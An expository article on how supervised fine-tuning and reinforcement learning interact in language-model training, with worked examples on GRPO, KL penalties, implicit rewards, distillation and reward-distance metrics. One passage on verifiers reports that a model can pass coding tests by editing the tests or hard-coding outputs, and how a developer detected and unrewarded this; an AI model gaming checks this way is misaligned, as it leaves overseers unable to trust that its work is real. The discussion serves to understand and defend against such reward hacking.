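# When expert examples and reward signals disagree in the fine-tuning of language models

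## How examples and rewards train a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any document but follows instructions unreliably. A shorter stage, called fine-tuning, then makes it useful as an assistant, a programmer or a mathematics problem solver. Fine-tuning relies on two signals, examples and rewards. The examples are good responses written by an expert, who may be a person or a stronger model, and the model learns to imitate them. A reward is a number given to each response the model writes, and the model learns to produce responses that score higher.

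Expert examples and rewards often agree. An expert's solution to an algebra problem, for example, usually receives full marks. But the two signals come from different sources, and on some prompts a different response receives a higher reward than the expert's. The result then depends on how each signal changes the model.

### The model as a policy

Researchers who train with rewards call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The notation π(y | x) means the probability of response y given prompt x. The model generates a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a three-token response whose tokens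 have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, which changes the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Examples and rewards both adjust the same parameters, so they can interfere with each other.

### Imitating the expert

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt with the expert's response y and lowers the loss

loss = −log π(y | x).

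The loss is zero when the model is certain to write what the expert wrote, and it grows as that response becomes less likely. For the three-token answer above, it is about 1.02. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the loss splits into one term per token, and training changes the model's predictions most for the tokens it gave the lowest probability. The formula does not take the quality of the response into account, so the expert's mistakes count as much as the expert's insights.

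### Raising the reward

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes the response itself and then receives a reward r(x, y). The aim is to make the average reward over the model's own responses as large as possible. Sampling words is not an operation one can differentiate, so RL uses an identity known as the policy gradient:

gradient of the average reward = average of [ r(x, y) × gradient of log π(y | x) ].

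The second factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more likely. SFT moves them in that direction for the expert's response, always with weight 1, while RL does so for whatever response the model writes, with the reward as the weight. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrote the SFT gradient as a policy gradient. Its reward is 1 for an exact copy of the expert's response and 0 for anything else, divided by the model's own probability of that response. If the model would produce the expert's response only once in a thousand tries, that one copy gets a weight of 1,000.

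Raw rewards make poor weights because they can reinforce bad responses. If every reward is between 5 and 6, training pushes up the probability of every response, including the bad ones. A better weight is the advantage, which is a response's reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which estimates the advantage by sampling several responses to one prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward, and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

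Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only the first is right. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual convention, which gives a reward of 1 to an answer equivalent to the known one and 0 to any other. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. In the basic version, every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so training makes the correct steps in a wrong answer less likely along with the mistake. If two of the four answers are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

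Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare right answers more weight relative to common ones. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses per question. One right answer among 64 has an advantage of about 7.9, while a right answer to a question the model gets right half the time has an advantage of 1. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.98 and 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias towards questions with little variation in correctness and discusses a proposal to drop the division. It also notes that a rare success on a hard question would then count for less, though it may be just what the model should learn from.

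### Where the number comes from

A reward model is a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt and fitted a network to the rankings. Researchers usually assume that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Since only differences count, the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the contractors' demonstrations, so a positive score means that the reward model rates a response above the average human example. Their reward models picked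 the response that people preferred about 72% of the time, and about 70% of the time for people whose rankings were not in the training data. The contractors agreed with one another at roughly the same rate, 73%.

A verifier is a program that checks a response by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on submitted code. It does not learn preferences or judge style, but it can still be wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports that passing the tests does not establish that a program is valid, since a model can edit the tests or hard-code the expected outputs. Reflection had another model inspect the solutions that passed and removed the reward for any obtained by cheating. For qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness, the company used written rubrics and reward models.

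### The pull back to the reference policy

Most RL on reward models comes with a leash. The designers fix a reference policy, usually the model as SFT left it, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses the new policy writes. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it becomes large when the new policy favours responses that were very unlikely under the reference. The objective becomes

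average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives two reasons for paying it: a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues added theirs to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, in which the score keeps rising after quality has stopped.

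This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Moving the reward inside the logarithm shows why the formula holds. The objective then equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side of the formula. The first term does not depend on π, so the objective is largest when the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero, which happens when π equals that distribution.

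To see what β does, suppose the reference policy assigns response A a probability of 0.8 and response B a probability of 0.2, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B.

| β | Probability of B at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 |

The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the model from where SFT left it. The optimum never includes a response that the reference policy could not produce, because the formula multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, and a probability of zero stays zero. Since the reference policy is normally the product of SFT, the expert examples still influence the model after SFT ends. The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, though, and actual runs stop before reaching it.

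### Whose text the model learns from

The signals also differ in who wrote the text. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model during training. Off-policy data, such as an expert's examples, come from elsewhere. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy imitation to watching a chess grandmaster play superb moves in positions a novice rarely reaches. A model that has only seen expert text has little practice at recovering from its own early mistakes, and in a long response one mistake leads to the next. RL is more like playing one's own games without a coach. The novice learns from positions they actually reach, but the only feedback is the result, which does not identify the losing move.

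*DeepSeekMath* gives a fairly direct comparison of two methods that sample solutions and train on the correct ones. One samples from the fixed SFT model, while the other, which is on-policy, samples from the current model as it trains. On two mathematics benchmarks, the methods did about equally well early in training, when the current model still resembled the SFT model. Later, the on-policy method did clearly better.

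### How developers combine the two signals

The oldest way to combine examples and rewards in language models is to train on the examples first and then run RL. The best-known case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described by Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, fitted a reward model to rankings on 33,000, and then ran RL on 31,000 with a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. People preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. During SFT, the loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data, but further passes kept raising both the reward model's score and the human ratings, so predicting unseen expert text was not quite the same as writing responses people liked.

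SFT still comes before RL in the training of reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 showed how much RL could achieve, but Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* that RL alone trained slowly and produced badly formatted answers in mixed languages. A preliminary round of SFT fixed these problems and became standard practice. The examples determine which behaviours the model has when RL begins, and the reward changes how common each one becomes. Reflection's engineers modelled this process on natural selection. In their model, a behaviour that scores above its alternatives becomes more common, one that scores below them becomes less common, and one that doesn't affect the reward stays about as common as SFT left it. With one constant fitted on a single run, their equation's predicted reward gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual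 gains across 318 runs.

A second arrangement adds the losses together:

total loss = RL loss + λ × SFT loss.

When training combines an SFT loss with an RL objective, each update includes the gradients of both, which partly cancel where they oppose each other. InstructGPT used an early, related method. RL had made the model worse at some standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewarded high probability on pretraining text. This reversed most of the decline without reducing human preference for the model's outputs. The text was ordinary writing rather than demonstrations, but the gradients combine in the same way. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer methods that add a weighted SFT loss to GRPO or switch between the two according to how well the model is doing.

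In on-policy distillation, the model in training, called the student, writes a response. A teacher model then computes how probable each of the student's tokens would have been had the teacher been writing. The advantage of a token is the teacher's log probability minus the student's, and the update then proceeds as in RL. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the advantage is −3.0. If the student gave 0.2 and the teacher gives 0.8, it is +1.4. Averaged over the student's choices, this lowers the KL divergence from student to teacher at each token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes variants that require more computation because they compare the two models over the whole vocabulary or over its most likely tokens. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the student determines where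 the supervision applies and the teacher supplies the target probabilities there.

In distillation, a teacher model scores each token of a student model's response instead of grading the response as a whole. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's penalty falls on the tokens that begin the mistaken phrases. The final answer is wrong but draws almost no penalty, because the teacher also gives it a high probability given the text before it. A verifier would have failed the whole response. Distillation can also take less compute than RL. Thinking Machines cites results from the team behind the Qwen3 models in which distillation reached 74.4% on a competition mathematics test with 1,800 hours of processor time, while RL reached 67.6% with 17,920 hours.

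Current pipelines mix these arrangements. Reflection trained two separate models for Beam, one for coding and reasoning and one for qualities such as safety and accuracy, each with a short round of SFT followed by RL. It then used both as teachers to train a single model through on-policy distillation. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) places distillation between SFT and RL, and reports that this consistently improved the results of RL.

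### A case where they part

Beam's training included short factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing pays only if the model is right more than half the time. One of the questions asks which north Texas newspaperman gets the credit for inventing "Two-Alarm Chili". (It was Wick Fowler.)

A human expert who has never heard of the chili might honestly write "I don't know" as the example response to this question. If the model does know the answer, it might name Fowler in three of four tries and decline in the other. SFT raises the probability of "I don't know" because the expert wrote it. Under GRPO the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, so "I don't know" has an advantage of −1.73 and RL lowers its probability. The example and the reward conflict, though neither is wrong, because the example reflects what the expert knew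 and the reward depends on what the model knows. Reflection avoided this problem by building its examples from a Beam model's own attempts, and it took examples that decline only from questions that model had never answered correctly.

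## What it means for an expert and a reward to disagree

In the chili example, imitation raises the probability of an answer and RL lowers it. An expert and a reward can disagree in other ways too, and a test for one kind of disagreement can miss another. At least four are worth separating:

- The expert's responses earn a lower reward than the model's own.
- The expert and the reward rank the possible responses differently.
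- The policy that best fits the expert is not the policy that is best for the reward.
- A training step towards the expert lowers the reward.

### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and a verifier accepts only B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The expert's mean reward is 0.2, because the expert writes B one time in five. The model's is 0.3. The score gap, which is the expert's mean reward minus the model's, is −0.1. If SFT worked perfectly, the model would copy the expert's probabilities, and its accuracy would fall from 30% to 20%.

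Training sets often contain just one expert response per prompt, so the measured gap depends on which response the expert happened to write. Response A scores 0.3 below the model's average, while B scores 0.7 above it. The gap averages −0.1 over many draws, but one draw in five is B, which makes the expert look much better than the model. Estimating the gap reliably requires several expert responses to the same prompt or an average over many prompts.

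Some methods assume there is no score gap. *UFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) merges SFT with preference training by giving every expert response the highest possible reward, 1, on the grounds that such data are of high quality. This worked well on conversational data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46 on an instruction-following test, while versions trained in separate stages scored 25 to 27. But in the example above, the rule would give A a reward of 1 when the verifier gives it 0, and nothing in the training would reveal the difference.

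### The reward implied by an expert's choices

Comparing rankings is harder, because an expert supplies responses and not scores. The expert's probabilities are a poor substitute, since an answer can be common simply because everyone writes it. What is distinctive about the expert is the difference from some reference policy. The implicit reward measures that difference:

implicit reward of y = β × log [ expert's probability of y / reference probability of y ].

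This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, solved for the reward instead of the policy. The full solution also contains β log Z(x), which is the same for every answer to a prompt and so does not affect how the answers rank. With the model as the reference and β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 0.34, −0.41 and −0.69. Putting these back into the formula gives the expert's probabilities; for A, 0.5 × exp(0.34) is 0.7. The expert's distribution is therefore the best policy for this reward and penalty.

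The choice of reference can reverse the ranking. If the model had written A, B and C with probabilities 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the same expert's implicit rewards would be −0.25, 0.92 and 1.61. C would rank first because the expert writes it five times as often as the model does, even though the expert writes it only one time in ten. An implicit reward describes how the expert would change the reference, rather than what the expert usually does.

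In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary SFT learns a reward of this kind. Their derivation has four steps.

1. They look for a policy that matches the expert's distribution while staying close to the reference. It minimises D(π, expert) + β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where D is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of the difference between two distributions.
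2. A standard identity rewrites any f-divergence as a maximum over functions that assign a number to each response. With −r as the name of that function, the problem becomes −min over r of { expert's average of f\*(−r) + max over π of [ average reward r under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] }. The function f\*, the convex conjugate of f, depends on which divergence one chose.
3. The inner maximum is the KL-penalised RL problem, which has a known solution. It allows them to replace r by β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant V, and V is also the value of the inner maximum.
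4. They choose total variation, a divergence for which f\*(t) = t. The two copies of V cancel, leaving the expert's average of β log π(y | x) − β log π_ref(y | x), which π should make as large as possible.

The reference term does not depend on π. The remaining term is the SFT loss multiplied by −β, so minimising the SFT loss also fits an implicit reward to the expert.

The argument has a gap. For total variation, f\*(t) = t holds only when t lies between −½ and ½. Wang and colleagues keep this restriction in the middle of the proof but drop it at the end. Even the three-answer example violates it at β = 1, because the highest and lowest implicit rewards are 1.03 apart and no constant can shift them both into an interval of length 1. A smaller β would make them fit, but log ratios add up over the tokens of a long response, so reducing β doesn't solve the problem in general.

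Every policy is optimal for some reward, provided the reference policy gives some probability to everything the policy writes, because we can solve the formula for the best policy backwards to find that reward. For example, an expert who always misspells "accommodate" has an implicit reward for misspelling it. The implicit reward therefore describes the expert's behaviour and gives no independent evidence of what the expert was trying to achieve.

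### Comparing the two rankings

A rank correlation measures how similarly the implicit reward and the explicit reward (the number from the verifier or reward model) order the answers. Kendall's version adds 1 for each pair of answers that the two rewards put in the same order, subtracts 1 for each pair they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. In the three-answer example, the correlation is zero because both rewards rank B above C, they rank A and B in opposite orders, and the explicit reward gives A and C the same score.

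A Kendall correlation of zero understates the disagreement, because it counts C as much as A, although the model writes A more than twice as often. Weighting each answer by the model's probability gives an ordinary correlation of −0.47 between the two rewards. Any such comparison should also stay within one prompt, because the omitted constant β log Z(x) varies from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt, since they imply the same preferences and the same best policy.

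*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* also uses Kendall's correlation, but to compare models with one another. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of one base model, each on a different quarter of a conversation dataset, and used the models' outputs to estimate the value of each step in solutions to mathematics problems. The four models ranked the steps almost identically. Models with the same origin and similar training would be expected to agree, so this does not show that their rankings track any outside reward. A second test comes closer to testing that link by measuring, during SFT, how well the implicit reward predicted annotators' choices between pairs of responses from AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark. Better predictions went with better benchmark results.

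Wang and colleagues also found that two training methods can both be described in terms of implicit rewards and still move a model in different directions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, treating the model's log ratio as the reward. When they alternated SFT with DPO, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose to 8%, 12% and 13% after the first three rounds of DPO, but fell back to about 5% after each following round of SFT.

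*Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (Shi, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a teacher's implicit reward with a verifier's reward. A student model generated four answers to each mathematics problem, and the paper computes the correlation between the two rewards within each group of four. The average correlation stayed positive throughout training, but on some problems it was near zero or negative. In about 65% of the groups it was undefined, because the verifier gave all four answers the same reward. The positive average is not very surprising, because the teacher had already gone through RL and would be expected to favour correct answers.

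### How the disagreements come apart

With the usual KL penalty and β = 1, the best policy for the explicit reward in the example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. The best policy for the implicit reward is the expert's own, at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The two policies are the same only if the explicit reward equals the implicit one plus a constant. Even rewards of 3, 2 and 1, which rank the answers as the expert does, give probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. Because the best policies will almost always differ, measuring how far apart they are is more informative than checking whether they differ.

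Training steps need a definition of their own. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, considered a small move from the model's probabilities towards a teacher's, in which each probability is multiplied by a small power of the ratio between the teacher's and the model's and the results are rescaled to add up to one. They proved that the mean reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the log ratio and the reward over the model's own choices. In the example the covariance is −0.09, so the reward begins to fall at once. (Gradient measures ask the same question about the network's parameters.)

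In the table, the model stays at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 while the expert and the rewards vary. A reversed pair is two answers that the implicit and explicit rewards rank in opposite order.

| Expert (A, B, C) | Rewards (A, B, C) | Score gap | Reversed pair | Best policies at β = 1 | Effect of a small step on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0 | −0.10 | A and B | differ | lowers it |
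| 0.71, 0.28, 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 | −0.02 | A and B | differ | raises it |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0.5 | +0.15 | B and C | differ | raises it |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | none | differ | none |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.34, −0.41, −0.69 | +0.18 | none | same | raises it |

The expert who writes C only 1% of the time is the odd case, because copying this expert completely would reduce B from 0.30 to 0.28, yet a small step toward the expert increases B. That step lowers C so much that both A and B gain probability, and B reaches 0.31 halfway along the path before it falls. The increase depends on the path, since B would decline from the start if training simply mixed the two distributions.

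With rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 for A, B and C, the expert puts B and C in the wrong order but still outscores the model by favouring A. Whether the mistake matters depends on what happens later. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that should prefer A to B to C but has learned to prefer A to C to B. The agent goes to A and looks perfectly reliable. If A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

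At least when the model is the reference, a negative score gap always comes with at least one reversed pair. If the implicit ranking never contradicted the explicit one, copying the expert would move probability from lower-scoring answers to higher-scoring ones, so the mean reward could not fall.

If the expert is identical to the model, imitation changes nothing, although the reward still favours B. Something similar happened with the wrong answer about the ice cubes, to which the teacher also gave a high probability. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as one of two ways distillation can go wrong. The teacher and the verifier disagree about the solution, but their updates do not oppose each other.

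Updates can also oppose each other when the expert scores better than the model. Whether a single token helps the model depends on its continuation value, the expected reward if the model writes the rest. Suppose the expert's way of starting a proof succeeds 90% of the time when the expert finishes it and 20% of the time when the model does, while the model's own way succeeds 40% of the time. The expert's complete proofs succeed far more often, but if training changes only the opening, every step towards the expert's opening lowers the model's reward.

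A model can also rank responses well but generate terrible ones. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model's implicit reward to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Given one valid and one invalid route, the implicit reward ranked the valid one higher in 99.3% of test cases, but the same model never produced a valid route when it had to generate one. An expert like this would rank answers almost perfectly and have a mean reward of zero.

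### Distances that ignore scale and shaping

The numerical difference between two rewards is a poor measure of how much they disagree. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a positive constant can make this difference arbitrarily large while leaving the order of all policies unchanged. Conversely, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for B are almost equal, but one favours B and the other favours avoiding it.

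Two rewards can also differ partway through a response and still have the same best policy. Suppose we change a reward by adding 5 points after the first line and subtracting them at the end. Every complete response keeps the same total, so the best policy stays the same, but a token-by-token comparison shows two large differences. This change is an example of potential shaping, which assigns a number, called the potential, to each partial response. It adds to each step's reward the potential after the step minus the potential before it, so the potentials in the middle cancel when the rewards are summed. If later rewards are discounted, the potential after the step gets the same discount.

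The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance of Gleave and colleagues removes the effects of shaping and scale. To each step's reward, it adds the average reward available from the next state, then subtracts the average available from the current state and a constant. This cancels any shaping. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps, which removes scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

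If we treat a whole response as one step, the adjustment only subtracts a constant. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this simplification for rewards that depend only on the state an agent reaches, and computes the EPIC distance directly from the correlation between the two rewards. In the three-answer example, the distance between the implicit and explicit rewards is 0.79 if we weight the answers equally and 0.86 if we weight them by the model's probabilities.

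Researchers can compute the EPIC distance between two rewards without training a policy on either, which saves a great deal of computing and lets them tell a bad reward from a failed training run. Gleave and colleagues also proved that regret, the reward lost by using the best policy for the wrong reward, is at most a constant times this distance. The constant is larger when the best policies often take steps that were rare in the data used to compare the rewards. This is a concern for language models because RL can produce many responses of a kind that hardly appeared in the original samples.

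Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC can be positive for two rewards that order every policy identically, and that its bound on regret depends on the size of the reward's numbers rather than, as it should, on how much reward there is to win or lose. Their STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison) first remove shaping and any reshuffling of reward among possible next states that leaves its average unchanged. They then divide each reward by its size and measure the distance between the results. In text generation, a token leads to only one next state, so the reshuffling affects only transitions that never happen. For the three answers, subtracting each reward's average and scaling the result to length 1 gives a straight-line distance of 1.58 on a scale from 0 to 2. This is twice the EPIC distance with equal weights, and in a one-step problem it carries the same information.

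STARC's main advantage is its theoretical guarantees. If the distance between two rewards is small, a policy change that raises one cannot lower the other by much, relative to its available range. If the distance is large, some policy change that raises one will substantially lower the other, but training may not make that change. In the example, switching from always writing B to always writing A raises the implicit reward but lowers the other reward by 1, its full range. Moving from the model's policy to the expert's lowers it by only 0.1.

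In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.78, and the corresponding STARC metric's was 0.86. Distances estimated from samples were less accurate. In a simulated control task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself as 0.90, although the true distance is 0. They attribute this to sampling noise, which always increases the estimate. The estimates still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order, so they are more useful for ranking rewards by distance than for measuring the distance itself.

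Ignoring a reward's scale can mislead when fine-tuning uses a KL penalty, because multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. If β is 1 and the verifier gives B a reward of 1, the best policy writes B 54% of the time. If the reward is 10, it writes B over 99.9% of the time. EPIC and STARC both put the distance between these two rewards at zero, even though the two trained models would behave quite differently.

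### Three hard cases

Suppose the right answer is one half, A is "1/2", B is "0.5", and the verifier accepts only decimals. The numbers in the example stay the same, with a score gap of −0.1, but the expert's answer is mathematically correct 90% of the time and the model's 80%. The expert and the verifier disagree only about notation. Grouping equivalent answers before scoring them changes the gap to +0.1, and the implicit reward of a correct answer becomes log(0.9/0.8), or 0.12.

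Implicit rewards are sensitive to wording. Razin and colleagues show that raising a response's implicit reward can leave a paraphrase's implicit reward unchanged or even lower it. When they reworded or translated the test responses, implicit rewards were generally less accurate than reward models trained on the same preferences, but on new subjects such as mathematics and code they were about as accurate or more so. These implicit rewards came from preference data, but an expert's log ratio depends on exact wording in the same way, so a low value for an oddly formatted answer is weak evidence that the expert would reject it.

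Now suppose A and B are equally good and both receive a reward of 1. The expert's mean reward is 0.9 and the model's is 0.8, and no pair is reversed. The expert's preference for A over B is a matter of taste and does not affect the reward. A test based on individual updates would still report a conflict. When the model writes B, the teacher's log ratio is −0.41, so distillation makes B less likely, while the verifier's reward is above average, so RL makes B more likely. Akhondzadeh and colleagues count this as a failure of distillation, since it unlearns a correct solution. That can be a real loss if the model is better at B's approach than at A's. But on average, a small step towards this expert raises the reward, because it also makes C less likely. I would call this a disagreement about what to do with B, but not about which answers are good.

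The last case is an expert who is right for reasons the reward does not measure. Suppose the prompt asks for a program that deletes old files. A asks the user to confirm first, and B deletes at once. The automatic tests cannot give the confirmation, so A fails, and the rewards are again 0, 1 and 0. Every quantity defined so far (the score gap, the rank correlation, the EPIC distance and the effect of a small step) has the same value as when A is wrong. No calculation from the expert's probabilities, the model's probabilities and the rewards can distinguish a careful expert from a mistaken one. That requires outside evidence, such as a second expert who reads the programs. The same is true when a preference model scores human writers below a language model.

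### Disagreement among reward models

Developers sometimes train several reward models for the same task, varying the data or the random starting point, and check how much their scores differ. A wide spread suggests that the preference data do not determine how good a response is. The spread measures uncertainty about the reward, and it can be large or small regardless of what the expert does.

Suppose five reward models all score A, B and C at 0, 1 and 0. The spread between reward models is zero, yet the expert still scores 0.1 below the model. Now suppose three of the five give 1 to A alone and two give 1 to B alone. The average scores are then 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the expert scores 0.50 and the model 0.42. The expert now agrees with the average reward, but the reward models disagree with each other about A and B. More comparisons of those two answers might settle that disagreement. In the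 unanimous case, more comparisons would not resolve the disagreement between the expert and the reward unless they contradicted the old ones.

Reward models that agree with one another can still be wrong. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models from different methods or data by the distances between them, and they consider a larger group more likely to be correct because several methods reached a similar result. This argument is weaker when the methods are less independent. For example, five reward models trained on ratings from the same hurried annotators can share the annotators' mistakes, and an expert who avoids those mistakes will then disagree with all five.

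## Whether imitation and reward training must conflict

Each disagreement described so far depended on the particular expert and reward. A verifier that accepted fractions, for example, would have removed one of them. *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that SFT and RL interfere whichever comes first, because the second stage always undoes part of what the first achieved. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) argues that SFT and RL serve a single objective and have no intrinsic conflict. The two papers use "conflict" in different senses, so their claims are less opposed than they appear.

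### RL after SFT

The first theorem of Niu and colleagues covers the usual order, SFT and then RL. It rests on five premises, the last of which is a choice about what to measure:

1. The prompts in both stages come from the same distribution.
2. Rewards stay within fixed limits.
3. SFT succeeds completely, so the model writes each response exactly as often as the expert does.
4. RL takes that model as its reference policy and reaches the exact optimum under the KL penalty.
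5. The SFT loss shows how much of the first stage survives.

The conclusion follows in a few lines. Write p_E for the expert's distribution. By premise 3 it is also the reference policy, so the known solution of the penalised problem gives

π_RL(y | x) = p_E(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−log π_RL(y | x) = −log p_E(y | x) − r(x, y)/β + log Z(x).

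Now average over the responses the expert writes. The left side becomes the SFT loss after RL, and the first term on the right becomes the SFT loss before it. The difference is

rise in SFT loss = log Z(x) − (expert's mean reward)/β.

Niu and colleagues show that the rise cannot be negative, because the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. The same result follows more directly from the fact that the rise is the expert's average of log p_E − log π_RL, which is the KL divergence from the expert's distribution to the RL optimum. It is zero only if every response the expert writes to a prompt receives the same reward.

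In the three-answer example, the expert writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After perfect SFT, the model matches these probabilities, and its SFT loss is 0.802 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the verifier accepts only B and β is 1, then Z is 0.8 + 0.2e, or 1.344. RL raises the probability of B from 20% to 40%. The SFT loss rises by 0.095 nats, which is the logarithm of Z (0.295) minus the expert's mean reward (0.2). At β = 0.1, the model writes B almost every time, and the loss rises by 6.39 nats.

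A rise in the SFT loss does not necessarily mean that the expert and the verifier disagree. If the verifier accepts only A, the expert's top choice, the loss still rises by 0.090 at β = 1 and by 2.64 at β = 0.1.

| The one answer rewarded | Rise at β = 10 | Rise at β = 1 | Rise at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (expert writes it 70% of the time) | 0.0010 | 0.090 | 2.64 |
| B (20%) | 0.0008 | 0.095 | 6.39 |
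| C (10%) | 0.0005 | 0.059 | 6.70 |

When the reward is on A, RL only sharpens the model, that is, it concentrates probability on an answer the model already preferred. At β = 1, the probability of A rises from 70% to 86%. The loss rises because the expert still writes B or C 30% of the time, and the sharpened model gives those answers less probability.

With a strong KL penalty, rewarding the expert's favourite answer produces the largest rise and rewarding the expert's rarest answer produces the smallest, which is the reverse of the order a measure of disagreement should give. For large β, the rise is close to the variance of the reward across the expert's answers, divided by 2β². A reward of 1 on a single answer has variance p(1 − p), where p is how often the expert writes that answer. This variance is 0.21 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.09 for C. Any variation in reward among the expert's answers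 therefore produces a rise, whether or not the reward contradicts the expert's preferences.

Premise 3 makes the result nearly inevitable. A model that matches the expert exactly has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change, even a random one, must raise it. Real SFT stops well short of that point. If the model instead starts at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its SFT loss is 0.887. With β = 1, RL lowers the loss to 0.807 when the reward is on A and raises it to 1.103 when the reward is on B. The sign of the change now depends on whether the reward favours or opposes the expert's choice. The same formula applies, with Z computed from the model's probabilities, and for large β the change is roughly minus the score gap divided by β. At perfect imitation the score gap is zero, so only the variance term remains.

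How much RL can raise reward depends on what "the expert's distribution" means. Many training sets contain only one response per prompt. A model that matched such a set exactly would always write that response, so RL would have no alternatives to reinforce and reward would not rise.

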